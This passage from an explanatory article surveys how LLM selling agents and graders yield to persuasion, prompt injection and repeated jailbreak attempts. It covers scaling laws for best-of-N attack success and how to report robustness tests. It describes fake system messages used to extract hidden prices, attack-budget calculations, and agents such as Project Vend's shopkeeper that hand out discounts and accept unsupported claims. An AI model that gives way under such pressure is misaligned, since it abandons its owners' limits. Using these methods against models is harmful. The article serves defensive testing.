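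*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, applies the equilibrium benchmark to auctions, markets and public goods games. It reports that models conceded too much, were vulnerable to anchoring and strategic pressure, and often reached inefficient outcomes even in simple games. These findings agree with those of Wang and colleagues, who used a different benchmark.

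More recent models are exploitable in this sense too, even without any persuasion. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six of them on a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. In this game, two players each pick one of two options, and one wins if the picks match while the other wins if they differ. A player must be unpredictable to avoid losing to an observant opponent. For each prompt, the experiment used half of a model's choices to pick the opponent's better option and the other half to measure what that option earned. The opponent earned between 16% and 56% more than its equilibrium payoff, depending on the model, with gains of 26% against Claude Haiku 5.5 and 24% against GPT-6 Luna.

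When the models could use a randomiser, the gains fell to 14% or less, and those against Haiku and Luna were no longer distinguishable from zero. A seller with a $40 limit, by contrast, needs to refuse every offer below $40, whatever else the message contains. It doesn't need to be unpredictable, because an opponent gains nothing from knowing that it will refuse.

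## What persuasive context adds to an unchanged offer

The opponents in the profit searches could change their prices, lie about the rules and imitate system commands, so we can't tell from their gains how much persuasion contributed. To measure that, a tester has to keep the offer fixed and vary only the text around it. Most published tests of this kind use decisions outside negotiation, such as grading an answer or choosing a restaurant.

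### The appeals, and why a model might respond to them

Researchers take most of these techniques from the study of human persuasion. A buyer can appeal to authority by citing an expert or an official body, to reciprocity by mentioning some trouble they have taken and asking for fair treatment in return, or to pity by describing a hardship. They can appeal to consistency by claiming that the agent has accepted similar offers before and should do so again, or create urgency by warning that the offer will soon lapse. They can also repeat the same demand turn after turn.

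Models may respond to such appeals because people in their training text often gave in to them, or because developers trained the models to be helpful. How much each contributes is conjecture.

How much the same appeal changes an agent's acceptance rate depends on how close the decision already was. If a plea doubles the odds of acceptance, an agent that accepted 50% of the time now accepts 67% of the time, while one that accepted 0.1% of the time now accepts about 0.2%.

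### Appeals attached to wrong answers

In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues had fourteen language models score mathematics solutions from 0 to 5. They took solutions containing a deliberate error and added a persuasive sentence, leaving the rest unchanged. The added sentence did not change the correct score, just as the $40 limit applies with or without a plea.

The table covers four of the models on six sets of problems, giving 24 average scores per technique. The third and fourth columns show the average change in score, calculated from the published results.

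| Appeal | Scores that rose, of 24 | Average change, four models | Average change, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with past judgments | 22 | +3.2% | +1.7% |
| Reciprocity for effort | 23 | +2.2% | +1.6% |
| The grader's identity as a logical model | 20 | +1.8% | 0.0% |
| Authority of an expert | 18 | +1.5% | −1.0% |
| Flattery | 16 | +0.4% | −1.1% |
| Majority opinion | 11 | −0.7% | −4.5% |
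| Pity | 7 | −1.0% | −1.8% |

Hwang and colleagues count every rise in score as a successful attack. But if an appeal had no effect, about 12 of the 24 scores would still rise by chance, so the results for majority opinion and pity don't show that those appeals worked. GPT-4o gave lower scores on all six sets when told that most people agreed with the solution. The pity messages may have failed because they revealed possible weaknesses in the solution. The published example includes an admission that the solution may have limitations, which is a sensible reason to give it a lower score.

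The largest increase in the table came from a consistency appeal, which raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on one set from 3.88 to 4.19. A shift that small changes a pass-or-fail decision only for solutions already close to the pass mark.

Two appeals together could raise scores by more than the sum of their separate effects. With Qwen2.5-14B, consistency raised scores by 2.4% and identity by 1.5%, but the combination raised them by 7.8%. This was the strongest of 21 pairs, and picking the best result after the fact tends to exaggerate the effect. Asking the same model to reason before grading didn't help on the one set of problems where Hwang and colleagues tried it. The persuasive language often appeared in the model's reasoning and inflated the score further.

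### Pressing the point over several turns

A buyer can also keep arguing after the first refusal. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) measured how long models keep correct answers under this kind of pressure. Their test, DuET-PD, has 2,246 multiple-choice questions about knowledge and safety, half of them reserved for training. When a model answered correctly, it received three messages in turn, each asserting that a particular wrong option was right. After each message, the software asked the original question again and left that exchange out of the conversation so that the check could not affect later answers.

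After the third message, GPT-4o had abandoned 51% of its correct answers to the knowledge questions and 12% of those to the safety questions. Llama 3.1 8B had abandoned 97% and 94%. The first message generally had the most effect.

Most of this effect appeared even without a persuasive argument. In the baseline condition, the messages asserted the wrong answer without giving a reason, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abandoned 32% of their correct answers on average. That figure rose to 40% to 41% when the message added evidence, logic or an official authority, but only to 34% or 35% with emotional appeals. For the seven smaller open models, assertion alone worked 76% of the time. None of the added arguments did better, and emotional appeals did about 10 percentage points worse.

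Giving way is sometimes correct in this test, because a user who disputes an answer may be right. GPT-4o accepted 85% of corrections when its first answer to a knowledge question was wrong. But a buyer cannot know better than the owner what price limit the owner has authorised.

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried to change models' answers to 1,236 yes-or-no questions, using up to four persuasive messages per question. They kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered with at least 95% confidence, to exclude changes that merely reflected initial uncertainty. GPT-4o-mini switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 16% of the general-knowledge questions and 57% of the medical ones. Llama 3.2 3B did so on 96% and 98%, and 82.5% of its changes came right after the first message.

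A larger model can change its decisions more often than a smaller one. Averaged over general knowledge, medicine and judgments about hate speech, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 changed its decision on 67% of the questions, while the 7-billion-parameter version did so on 51%.

The same appeal also had opposite effects on different models. When the persuader claimed to be a supervisor, the share of general-knowledge questions on which Llama 3.3 70B switched rose from 55% to 68%, while Mistral 7B's fell from 91% to 73%. Combining several techniques made GPT-4o-mini switch more often than the single technique that worked best on it, but made Mistral switch much less often. An opponent therefore can't rely on a general ranking of appeals and has to find out what works on the particular target.

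A buyer also couldn't use some of the techniques that Huang and colleagues tested. The strongest one against GPT-4o-mini was a system prompt that gave the model low self-esteem, and only the owner or someone else who writes the agent's instructions could add that.

In another run, the models rated their confidence from 0 to 5 with every answer. The ratings fell step by step before a model changed its answer, and answers that started with lower ratings were more likely to change. Asking for the rating lowered average resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject, so it was not a safeguard.

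Confidence could also explain why GPT-4o-mini did much better on general knowledge here than on DuET-PD's knowledge questions, only 43% of which it initially answered correctly. This is a conjecture, because the two studies used different messages. If it is right, a buyer gains little by disputing that 38 is less than 40, because the agent can be sure of that. Raising doubt about whether the limit applies to this desk would be more promising, and is similar to how Schelling's negotiator reinterprets an opponent's commitment.

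### Fake awards and fast replies

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft tested these appeals in a simulated market. Agents acting for customers look for a restaurant or a building contractor, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for an order. To test manipulation, the researchers added text to a business's description. Depending on the version, the text contained fake awards and certificates, invented reviews and customer numbers, or warnings about food poisoning or poor work at other businesses. Two further versions used prompt injection rather than persuasion.

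Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed virtually no response to either the ordinary appeals or the stronger injected instructions. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted the ordinary appeals, although Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to injected instructions in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B paid the manipulative business more when it used ordinary appeals, and often gave it all their payments when it used injected instructions. The researchers wrote these texts in advance and didn't adapt them to each model, so they tested the stronger models' resistance only to stock appeals, not to wording found through a search.

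In a separate test of the order in which proposals arrived, every model strongly favoured the first one, including the models that had resisted the appeals. The weakest preference was GPT-4.1's in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o chose the first every time in some conditions. A business could gain more from replying quickly than from any claim about awards, without changing its terms.

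### A tournament in which the holder mattered most

To test how powerful appeals are, Sadab and colleagues measured how much a negotiator's choice of words explains what it gets. They used 1,049 games among fifteen agents, each of which played both sides against all the others. In every game, a requester had up to ten turns to raise money from a holder with $100. The requester could appeal to emotion, urgency or logic, but its instructions ruled out threats, coercion and deception.

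Because every requester met every holder, the outcomes can be separated into parts:

t = μ + H + R + M + e

Here t is the share of the money transferred in a game and μ is the overall average. H is the holder's tendency to give more or less than average, and R is the requester's tendency to obtain more or less. M allows for requesters that do unusually well against particular holders, and e is the variation between games with the same two agents. The variance of each part shows how much it contributes to the differences between games.

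Differences between holders accounted for 47% of the variance, differences between requesters for 2%, and particular pairings for another 3%. Nearly all the rest was variation between repeated games. Holders' average losses ranged from nothing for Grok 4.1 Fast to 84% of the money for a model that Sadab and colleagues had fine-tuned to persuade. The average share that requesters obtained varied much less, from 9% to 32%.

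A few extreme agents produced part of this gap. Three holders gave away almost nothing, and two models fine-tuned for persuasion gave away a lot. With these five excluded as holders, and the two fine-tuned models also excluded as requesters, the split was 22% for holders and 4% for requesters. The holders' share was then an estimated 5 times the requesters' share, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 8.9. Holders still mattered more, but it is unclear whether the difference was slight or large.

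A model's skill in one role was a poor predictor of its skill in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the stronger requesters but gave away 30% of its money as a holder. An owner who chooses a selling agent for its persuasive messages may therefore get one that concedes easily.

### One person or a group in need

The fifteen requesters might have had little influence because they all wrote similar messages. Sadab and colleagues tested this by changing the requesters' cause. In half the games, the requester raised money for one identifiable person, and in the other half for a group of people in a crisis. This clearly affected the messages, as requesters named a protagonist in 80% of their turns when appealing for one person and 44% when appealing for a group.

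Holders gave 19.8% of their money on average in the first case and 22.0% in the second. An ordinary significance test found no difference, but a small experiment can miss a real effect. An equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen size, ruled out differences above 0.2 standard deviations, or about $6.50 per game. It could not rule out differences above 0.15 standard deviations, or about $4.90. The two cases are therefore equivalent only in the sense that their averages are within a few dollars of each other, and an unusual message could still work much better than the rest.

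Most of the small difference that remained came from a technical fault. The fault stopped the requester on the first turn in 35 games about one person, and the analysis counted these as games in which the holder gave nothing. Excluding them reduces the standardised difference from 0.07 to 0.02.

Requesters did obtain more in games where their messages named a dollar amount, expressed thanks or used urgent language, even after accounting for which two agents were playing. But the concessions may have led to this language, because games last longer when the holder concedes, which gives the requester more chances to ask for a sum or say thank you. Together, seven such features added less than 4 percentage points to the variance explained by the agents' identities and the cause.

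### What the first reply predicts

The holders that lost little mostly refused the opening request. Every holder that refused at least 75% of first requests gave away less than 13% of its money overall. The rank correlation between first-turn refusal and total losses was −0.73, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. It was about the same when Sadab and colleagues estimated refusals from one half of the games and losses from the other. Twenty opening requests per agent were enough to produce a ranking nearly as good.

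Some holders often agreed to give money but gave small amounts. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused only 27% of first requests, yet it gave an average of $4.53 on the first turn and lost 10.8% overall.

Holders went on to give away everything in 4% of games where their first concession was $5 or less, and in 80% of games where it was between $25 and $50. Few games ended with a loss between half and the full amount, and more would have if holders usually wore down gradually. The timing of the first concession mattered less than its size. Holders lost 38.5% on average when they first conceded on the opening turn and 41.6% when they did so later.

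This pattern does not prove that a large early concession causes the later ones, because a holder that gives $40 on the first turn may be inclined to give money throughout. A tester could separate the two explanations by inserting an early concession into randomly chosen conversations and checking whether the same model then gives more.

### How this fits with the gains from optimisation

In the profit searches, rewriting one opponent's instructions at least roughly doubled its surplus in most of the games. This is compatible with requester identity accounting for 2% of the variance in the tournament, because a variance share describes only the agents that took part. If fourteen of the requesters had obtained $20 on average and the fifteenth had obtained $80, requester identity would have accounted for about 18% of the variance. The tournament contained no requester like that, but an opponent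 might find one by searching.

The tournament's requesters all worked from one of two fixed prompts, and nobody selected the versions that earned the most from each holder. Wang and colleagues did select the most successful versions, and they compared the same model before and after the search, so they tested the effect of searching, at least for their games and targets. Sadab and colleagues trained one small model to ask more effectively, but they did not optimise it against the holder trained to refuse, and it got almost nothing from that holder.

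The effect of lying is still conjecture, because the tournament banned lying and Wang and colleagues did not repeat their search with lying forbidden.

The holders also had an easier task than Wang and colleagues' targets. They lost money with every gift, so they could protect themselves by refusing everything. The targets could profit from good deals, so they had to tell them apart from bad ones. The desk agent must do the same, since it never sells the desk if it rejects every offer.

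Sadab and colleagues instructed every holder to prioritise keeping its money. They did not test a neutral instruction or a numerical limit. The large differences between holders may partly reflect how strongly each model followed the instruction. A firm numerical limit might make a weak holder more reliable, but a model that gives money away despite the instruction might ignore the limit too.

The two experiments also shared no target models, so differences between the models could explain some of the contrast. A direct test would put ordinary and optimised requesters against the same holders, forbid deception in half the games, and give half the holders a numerical limit.

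### Warm agents and ruthless ones

Whereas the tournament gave different models nearly the same instructions, an international negotiation competition varied the instructions and ran every agent on GPT-4o-mini. According to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) by Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 253 people wrote the instructions, and the agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental agreement and a job offer in about 120,000 negotiations. GPT-4.5 rated how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy.

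Warm agents reached deals more often but claimed less of the value in those deals, while dominant agents claimed more. Warmth can still leave a buyer better off on average. For example, if a chair is worth $50 to a buyer, a warm buyer who gets a deal 90% of the time at $44 gains an average of 0.9 × 6 = $5.40, while a cold buyer who gets one 60% of the time at $42 gains 0.6 × 8 = $4.80.

In these negotiations, warmth mainly kept the other side from walking away, and there is little sign that it secured better prices. It could still help a buyer who wants more chances to try different offers. The link is only a correlation, and people who wrote warm instructions may have written better instructions in other ways.

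The later version in *PNAS* covers more than 180,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes some of the entrants. Opponents often walked away from an agent told to win by ruthless tactics, so it struggled to claim value. An agent told to act like a therapist, and then to use what it learned to get as much as it could, did well. The overall winner worked out its objectives and when it would walk away before each negotiation.

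Another strong entrant used prompt injection instead of persuasion. It sent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking the other agent to list its offers from first to last and falsely promising not to see the answer. In the desk example, a trick like this could reveal the owner's $35 reservation price if the owner had put it in the agent's instructions, but not if the instructions contained only the $40 limit.

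### A shop that customers talked into discounts

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, mostly Anthropic employees, over Slack. It was instructed to make a profit but was given no minimum price.

Customers talked the model into issuing numerous discount codes, and others used the codes to lower prices they had already been quoted. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the staff discount because nearly every customer was staff, the model agreed and announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic speculated that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

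Anthropic's follow-up report on *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which the company used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better tools and instructions. It also added a second agent as the shopkeeper's manager. Discounts then fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

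Counting only discounts would therefore overstate how firm the shop had become. Like the buyer's rebate for the desk, a refund has the same effect as a discount, and some of the shop's refunds returned the full price.

The newer models still accepted unsupported claims. During a vote on a name for the manager, one employee told the shopkeeper that an entire part of the company had voted for a particular choice. The shopkeeper accepted this without evidence and, after a further suggestion, announced that an employee had been elected as the shop's actual chief executive. Anthropic had to restore the manager agent.

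The shop was an informal trial with no control group, and the model, tools, instructions and management all changed during it. Anthropic notes that its employees, who were the customers, had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Their fatigue, which would not affect a program that generates appeals, probably made the shopkeeper look firmer than it was.

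## How many tries a break takes and what a clean test shows

A buyer's program can keep sending reworded messages as long as another try is worthwhile, so a model that keeps to its limit after one message may still abandon it after a thousand.

### The same chance on every try

Suppose every message offering $30 for the desk goes to a fresh copy of the agent, and each copy accepts with probability p. One try fails with probability 1 − p. The copies have no memory of each other, so all N tries fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one succeeds is

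S(N) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.02, this gives 64% for 50 tries and 95% for 149. If the buyer picks a new wording at random each time, the formula still holds, with p as the average acceptance rate over all the wordings.

The average wait for the first acceptance, W, is 1/p tries, where p is the chance that any one try is accepted. This follows from W = 1 + (1 − p)W, because the buyer always spends one try and, with probability 1 − p, is then back at the start. At p = 0.02 the average is 50 tries, but a few very long waits raise it, and more than half of buyers need 35 or fewer.

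### Easy cases and hard cases

An opponent usually faces many cases, such as different sellers' agents, and p differs between them. The attack success rate at N is the average of S(N) over all cases.

Two markets of ten agents can have the same average p of 2% but differ in how many limits break. If every agent accepts 2% of the time, a buyer who makes 50 tries on each can expect to break 64% of the limits. If one agent accepts 20% of the time and the other nine never accept, the buyer can expect to break only 10% with the same number of tries. Putting an average p into the formula therefore overstates how many cases break when p varies between agents.

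Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern for prompt injection, according to VentureBeat. On a system with a graphical interface and no extra safeguards, a single try worked 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th try. If p, the chance that a single try works, had been 17.8% in every case, 20 tries would have brought the rate to 98%. Safeguards lowered the rate at 200 tries to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 tries failed even without safeguards, so p also depends heavily on where the agent works.

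The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, found that repeating its attacks on agents raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases. If every attack had a 57% chance of succeeding on each try, two tries would have brought the rate to about 82%.

### How the unbroken share falls

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, modelled the differences between their cases, which were 159 harmful requests. They used all twelve combinations of three automated attacks, two targets (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judging models. One attack randomly changed letters and capitals, and the other two used language models trained to write adversarial text.

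The model assumes that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1).

The smaller α is, the more cases have a p close to zero. Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives the share of cases still unbroken after N tries:

1 − S(N) = Γ(α+β) Γ(β+N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α+β+N)] ≈ C × N^(−α).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and C is the constant Γ(α+β)/Γ(β). The power law arises because, after N failed tries, the cases that remain unbroken are mostly those with p below about 1/N. Near zero the density of p is proportional to p^(α−1), so the share of cases below 1/N is proportional to (1/N)^α.

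A tester who has measured the success rate at n tries can avoid calculating C:

1 − S(N) ≈ (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose 100 tries break half the cases, and α, estimated from the number of successes in each case, is 0.4. At 1,000 tries, the unbroken share is 0.5 × 0.1^0.4, or about 20%, so about 80% of cases have broken. At 10,000 tries, about 92% have broken. Solving the formula for the number of tries shows that the opponent needs 100 × (0.5/0.05)^(1/0.4), or about 32,000 tries, to break 95% of cases.

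The unbroken share falls faster when α is larger. This follows from Feng and colleagues' theorem, although they state the reverse in one sentence about required budgets.

Using 100 tries per request, the Beta formula predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the basic law, had an average error of 12.04 points. It fails because it estimates p as exactly zero for any request that never succeeded in 100 tries, and so treats that request as unbreakable for any number of tries. For example, random letter changes broke GPT-4.1-mini on 92.6% of requests by the 1,000th try, according to one judge. The simpler method had predicted 77.2% and the Beta formula 89.4%.

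The attack that works best on one try may not work best over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one of the trained attackers succeeded more often on a single try than random letter changes did. Within 15 tries the letter changes had overtaken it, and at 1,000 tries their success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the trained attacker. This is probably because the trained attacker did well on some requests and had almost no chance on others, while the letter changes had a small chance per try on nearly all of them. A seller who tests each attack only once could therefore prepare for the one that is less successful over many tries.

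### Whether the exponent stays fixed

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that no single α fits the whole curve. In this model, the logarithm of p is roughly normally distributed across cases, so fewer cases have a p extremely close to zero than under a Beta distribution. The unbroken share then falls more and more steeply on a logarithmic scale, so an α fitted to the first 100 tries understates success at large N.

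To test this, Biroli sent 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 400 harmful requests to two small Qwen models. The alterations were mostly noise added to the numbers that represent the words, which requires access to the model's weights. The local exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 tries. Biroli's model, fitted to 100 altered versions per request, predicted the share of requests still unbroken after more tries to within a factor of about 1.2. The Beta model was off by a factor of 1.7 to 2.

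Feng and colleagues' results fit this criticism. Their predictions for 1,000 tries were too low in nine of the twelve combinations and too high in two. The 80% in the example above is therefore more likely too low than too high.

Biroli's success rates are less reliable than the shape of the curve. A human audit of the smaller Qwen model's answers found that only 14% of those flagged by the main judging model were actually harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. Biroli's model still made better predictions than the Beta model when both were tested on the stricter judge's labels.

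The size of the test set also affects the curve. Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to a much steeper exponential fall. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test cases. Once every case but the hardest has broken, the rest of the curve describes only that case, and a single case follows the basic law. A tester with 400 cases therefore can't learn much about how the unbroken share behaves below about 1 in 400.

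Biroli also varied how many times the attacker repeated one altered version before moving on. For hard cases, early repeats helped about as much as new versions. Further repeats helped less after roughly six for one Qwen model and eight or nine for the other. A buyer who finds new wordings slow to write could therefore send each one several times.

### From refusals to sales

All these curves come from refusals of harmful requests, so applying them to negotiation is an inference. The basic law holds for any repeated independent tries, but p could be distributed differently in sales. An offer of $39 against a $40 limit may have a much higher p than an offer of $20, so α would depend on which offers the buyer makes.

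Some agents might also have a p of exactly zero. Under both the Beta model and Biroli's, every case breaks eventually, but if 30% of the agents in a market never sold below their limit, the curve would level off at 70%. A tester can check whether the curve flattens as N grows, but an agent with p = 0 looks the same as one with p = 0.00001 at any practical number of tries.

### When the opponent learns between tries

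The models above describe tries that don't depend on earlier responses. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Franco tested what adaptive search adds against three recent Anthropic models. An attacking model sent each target 7,826 harmful requests, once with a single persuasive reframing and once with a three-round search. The attack counted as a success if at least four of five judging models rated the answer harmful.

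| Target | One persuasive message | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 3.00% | 8.52% |
| Fable 5 | 0.42% | 5.02% |
| Fable 5.1 | 7.63% | 8.75% |

The search multiplied the success rate by twelve for Fable 5 but barely raised it for Fable 5.1. If a persuasive message had a 7.63% chance of succeeding on every request, at least one of ten independent messages would succeed on 55% of requests. The comparison is rough because the search used a different method, but it suggests that a few requests were easy to break and most were very hard.

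Around half of the successful searches against the two Fable models succeeded in the first round. This could mean that the searcher learned little from the responses. It would also happen if the easy cases broke first and left only hard ones. In the Beta model, after N failures on a case, the chance that the next try works is

α / (α + β + N).

With α = 0.4, this is below 0.4% after 100 failures and below 0.04% after 1,000. The failures show that the opponent is probably dealing with a hard case, but they don't make the target any firmer.

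### What a break costs

A buyer can use these falling odds to decide when to stop. Let G be the gain from a break and c the cost of a try. If the buyer knows p, another try is worth making as long as pG is greater than c, however many have failed. If the buyer doesn't know p and the Beta model holds, the buyer should stop once α × G / (α + β + N) drops below c. For example, if a break would save $10 on the desk, each try costs 2 cents and α = 0.4, the buyer should stop after at most 0.4 × 10 / 0.02 = 200 failures. At $1 per try, the buyer should stop after at most four.

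A search for a reusable method costs more at the start. The profit-driven search by Wang and colleagues tested at most 60 prompts, each over several games. At five games per prompt and 5 cents per game, the search would cost at most $15. In their sale game, the optimised prompts raised the opponent's average profit by between 18.90 and 31.15 per deal. If those units were dollars, the extra profit from the first deal would cover the cost of the search. At 20 games per prompt, the search would cost at most $60, which the extra profit from two to four deals would cover.

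The gain on a desk is smaller, and a prompt optimised on one agent may fail on others. If the search costs C and the prompt works on a share s of sellers' agents, the number of deals needed to break even is

C / (sG − c).

With C = $15, G = $10, c = $0.05 and s = 20%, the break-even point is 15/1.95, or about eight deals. A dealer who buys hundreds of desks would easily recover the cost, but someone who needs only one would not. The calculation assumes the prompt keeps working. If sellers change their models or instructions every week, the buyer has to make those eight deals within the week.

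Besides the cost of computing, a failed attempt can lose the buyer a deal they wanted. Suppose the desk is worth $50 to the buyer, who could pay the $40 asking price and keep a surplus of $10. An attack that gets it for $30 yields a surplus of $20. If the seller's agent walks away whenever the attack fails, the attack has to work more than half the time to beat paying the asking price. If the buyer can return after a failure and pay $40, they lose only the computing cost of the attempt.

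### Practice, repeated tries and a single conversation

The number of tries also depends on where the buyer makes them. A buyer who has a copy of the seller's agent can practise on it as much as their computing power allows, and the seller sees none of the failures. If the agent accepts only one wording in 1,000, the buyer can try all 1,000 on the copy, repeat the promising ones to rule out luck, and send only the best one to the seller.

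Without a copy of the seller's agent, the buyer has to try the wordings on real sellers. Sellers can log the messages, charge for them or block the buyer's account, and the desk may sell to somebody else in the meantime. The basic law applies as long as the tries are independent, which means each message reaches an agent with no memory of the others. The tries are no longer independent if the marketplace shows the agent the buyer's earlier offers.

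In a single conversation, the agent reads each new offer together with its own earlier refusals. The chance of a break within N offers is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N),

where p₂ is the chance that the agent accepts the second offer after refusing the first, and so on. Earlier refusals may make the agent more consistent, so that these chances fall, or the pressure may add up and make them rise. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, the first persuasive message generally had the most effect. A tester can't infer the result of a ten-message conversation from ten separate ones, and has to run the whole conversation many times.

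These differences create a problem for an owner who wants buyers to believe the limit. Schelling's bargaining agent is in a strong position when the other side can see that its instructions are fixed. An owner could try to get the same advantage by publishing the model's name and full instructions, so that anyone can check that the agent really has a $40 floor. But this would also give every buyer a copy to practise on, and they could look for wording that makes the agent sell below that floor. The owner could instead show the policy to an independent tester and publish only the results, though buyers would have to trust the tester.

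### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a tester sends the agent n random offers below the limit and it refuses them all. This result doesn't prove that p is zero, but it does make a large p implausible. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

For 3,000 clean trials, the bound on the break rate is about 0.001 per try. Even at a rate this low, an opponent with many tries may get a break. If the true rate equals the bound from n clean trials, the chance of at least one break in N tries is 1 − 0.05^(N/n). The table shows this chance for different tests.

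| Clean trials | Upper bound on p | Break within 100 tries | Break within 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The percentages are the worst cases the test can't rule out, and the real p may be much lower. To show with 95% confidence that an opponent making 1,000 tries has less than a 5% chance of at least one success, the tester needs about 58,000 clean trials, or 58 for each try.

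The trials also have to be independent. A tester who sends 30 wordings 100 times each has run 3,000 trials but tested only 30 wordings. If the agent's answer depends mostly on the wording, a clean test shows only that fewer than about 10% of wordings work. Similarly, 3,000 offers for one desk provide little evidence about how the agent would sell a car.

However many trials a tester runs, the bound describes only the wordings that the tester's generator produces, and an adaptive opponent looks for different ones. If one wording in a million works every time, 3,000 random trials will almost certainly miss it. The bound of 0.001 is still correct, because the average p is tiny, but an opponent who finds that wording will always succeed.

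NIST recommends testing an agent with attacks optimised for that agent. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the attacks from earlier evaluations much better than its predecessor did, but when NIST's evaluators developed new attacks for the upgraded model, the measured attack success rate rose sharply.

### A small search budget can make a target look robust

An adaptive test can also mislead if it stops too early. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, showed this with a retriever, a small model that ranks passages by their relevance to a question. Their attack edited an irrelevant passage, for example by swapping letters or deleting words, until the retriever ranked it first. They compared an ordinary retriever with one they had trained to resist such edits.

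Both searches were beam searches. The smaller one kept 8 versions of the passage, tried 8 edits of each and stopped after 128 steps, so it scored up to 8,192 candidates. The larger one kept 16 versions, tried 16 edits of each and ran for up to 512 steps, for a maximum of about 131,000 candidates.

| Retriever | Success with the smaller search | Success with the larger search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.16% | 99.66% |
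| Trained to resist edits | 9.28% | 78.01% |

With the smaller search, the training appears to prevent 87% of the successful attacks, but when the search is allowed sixteen times as many edits, the training prevents only 22%. The trained retriever can still be broken, but attacks take several times as many edits. In the larger search, the average rose from about 63 to 263, counting each failed search as 512.

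A retriever is in one respect easier to attack than a selling agent, because it returns a numerical score for every edit instead of just a refusal. The edits also turned parts of the passages into nonsense, which a rule allowing only paraphrases would exclude. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about negotiation, but a seller's test with 50 rewordings could mislead for the same reason.

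### What a test report should state

A report that an agent "kept its limit in 99% of tests" is of little use to an owner who doesn't know what the tests were. The table shows what a useful report on the desk agent could include.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Equivalence rule | Any message that leaves the seller with $38, including rebates and added arguments, but no fake system text |
| Access | The opponent sees replies only, and can practise on a copy with the same instructions |
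| Budget | 5,000 queries for each of 150 items, with a fresh copy for every conversation |
| Search method | A named language model rewrites the offers and keeps the best four in each round, starting again for each version of the agent |
| Success curve | Share of limits broken after 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 queries, with confidence intervals |

The equivalence rule determines which successes count. If the rule excludes fake system text, a clean result doesn't show how the agent would respond to it. The report should also say how the tester recognised a break. The choice of judge can change the result in tests of refusals. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the same attack on Llama 3.1 8B had a success rate of 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other. Franco's ranking of the models also depended on the threshold. Fable 5.1 was the least robust when at least three of the five judges had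 to agree, but Opus 4.8 was the least robust when one or two were enough.

The budget should count everything the opponent used, including practice. A search that sends 5,000 queries to a copy and one to the live agent has a budget of 5,001, even though the live agent receives only one message. The number of test cases also matters. When Feng and colleagues cut their test set from 159 requests to 40, the average error of their predictions rose from 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points.

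A description of the search method has to name the attacking model. Franco used a newer attacker against Fable 5.1 than against the other two targets, so part of the difference between Fable 5.1's results and theirs may come from the attacker.

Readers can use the success curve to look up how often an attack works within the number of tries they expect an opponent to make. For a marketplace that allows each buyer three messages, the start of the curve applies unless buyers can practise elsewhere, in which case the far end does. The curve also shows which attacks start slowly but overtake others after more tries.

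The report should also show how the agent handles acceptable offers, since an agent that never replies can't break its limit. In Franco's comparison, Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of the attacks and Opus 4.8 to 9%. Counting only the requests that got a reply, the adaptive search succeeded about equally often against both (9.7% and 10.1%). The equivalent check for the desk agent is how often it accepts a plain offer of $41.

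Each new version of the agent needs its own report. Across the two attacks that Franco ran on all three models, the success rate was 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for its successor, Fable 5.1. The newer attacker may explain some of the increase, but an owner who upgraded based on the old result would not have known about the increase at all.

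## Training and instructing a model to hold its limit
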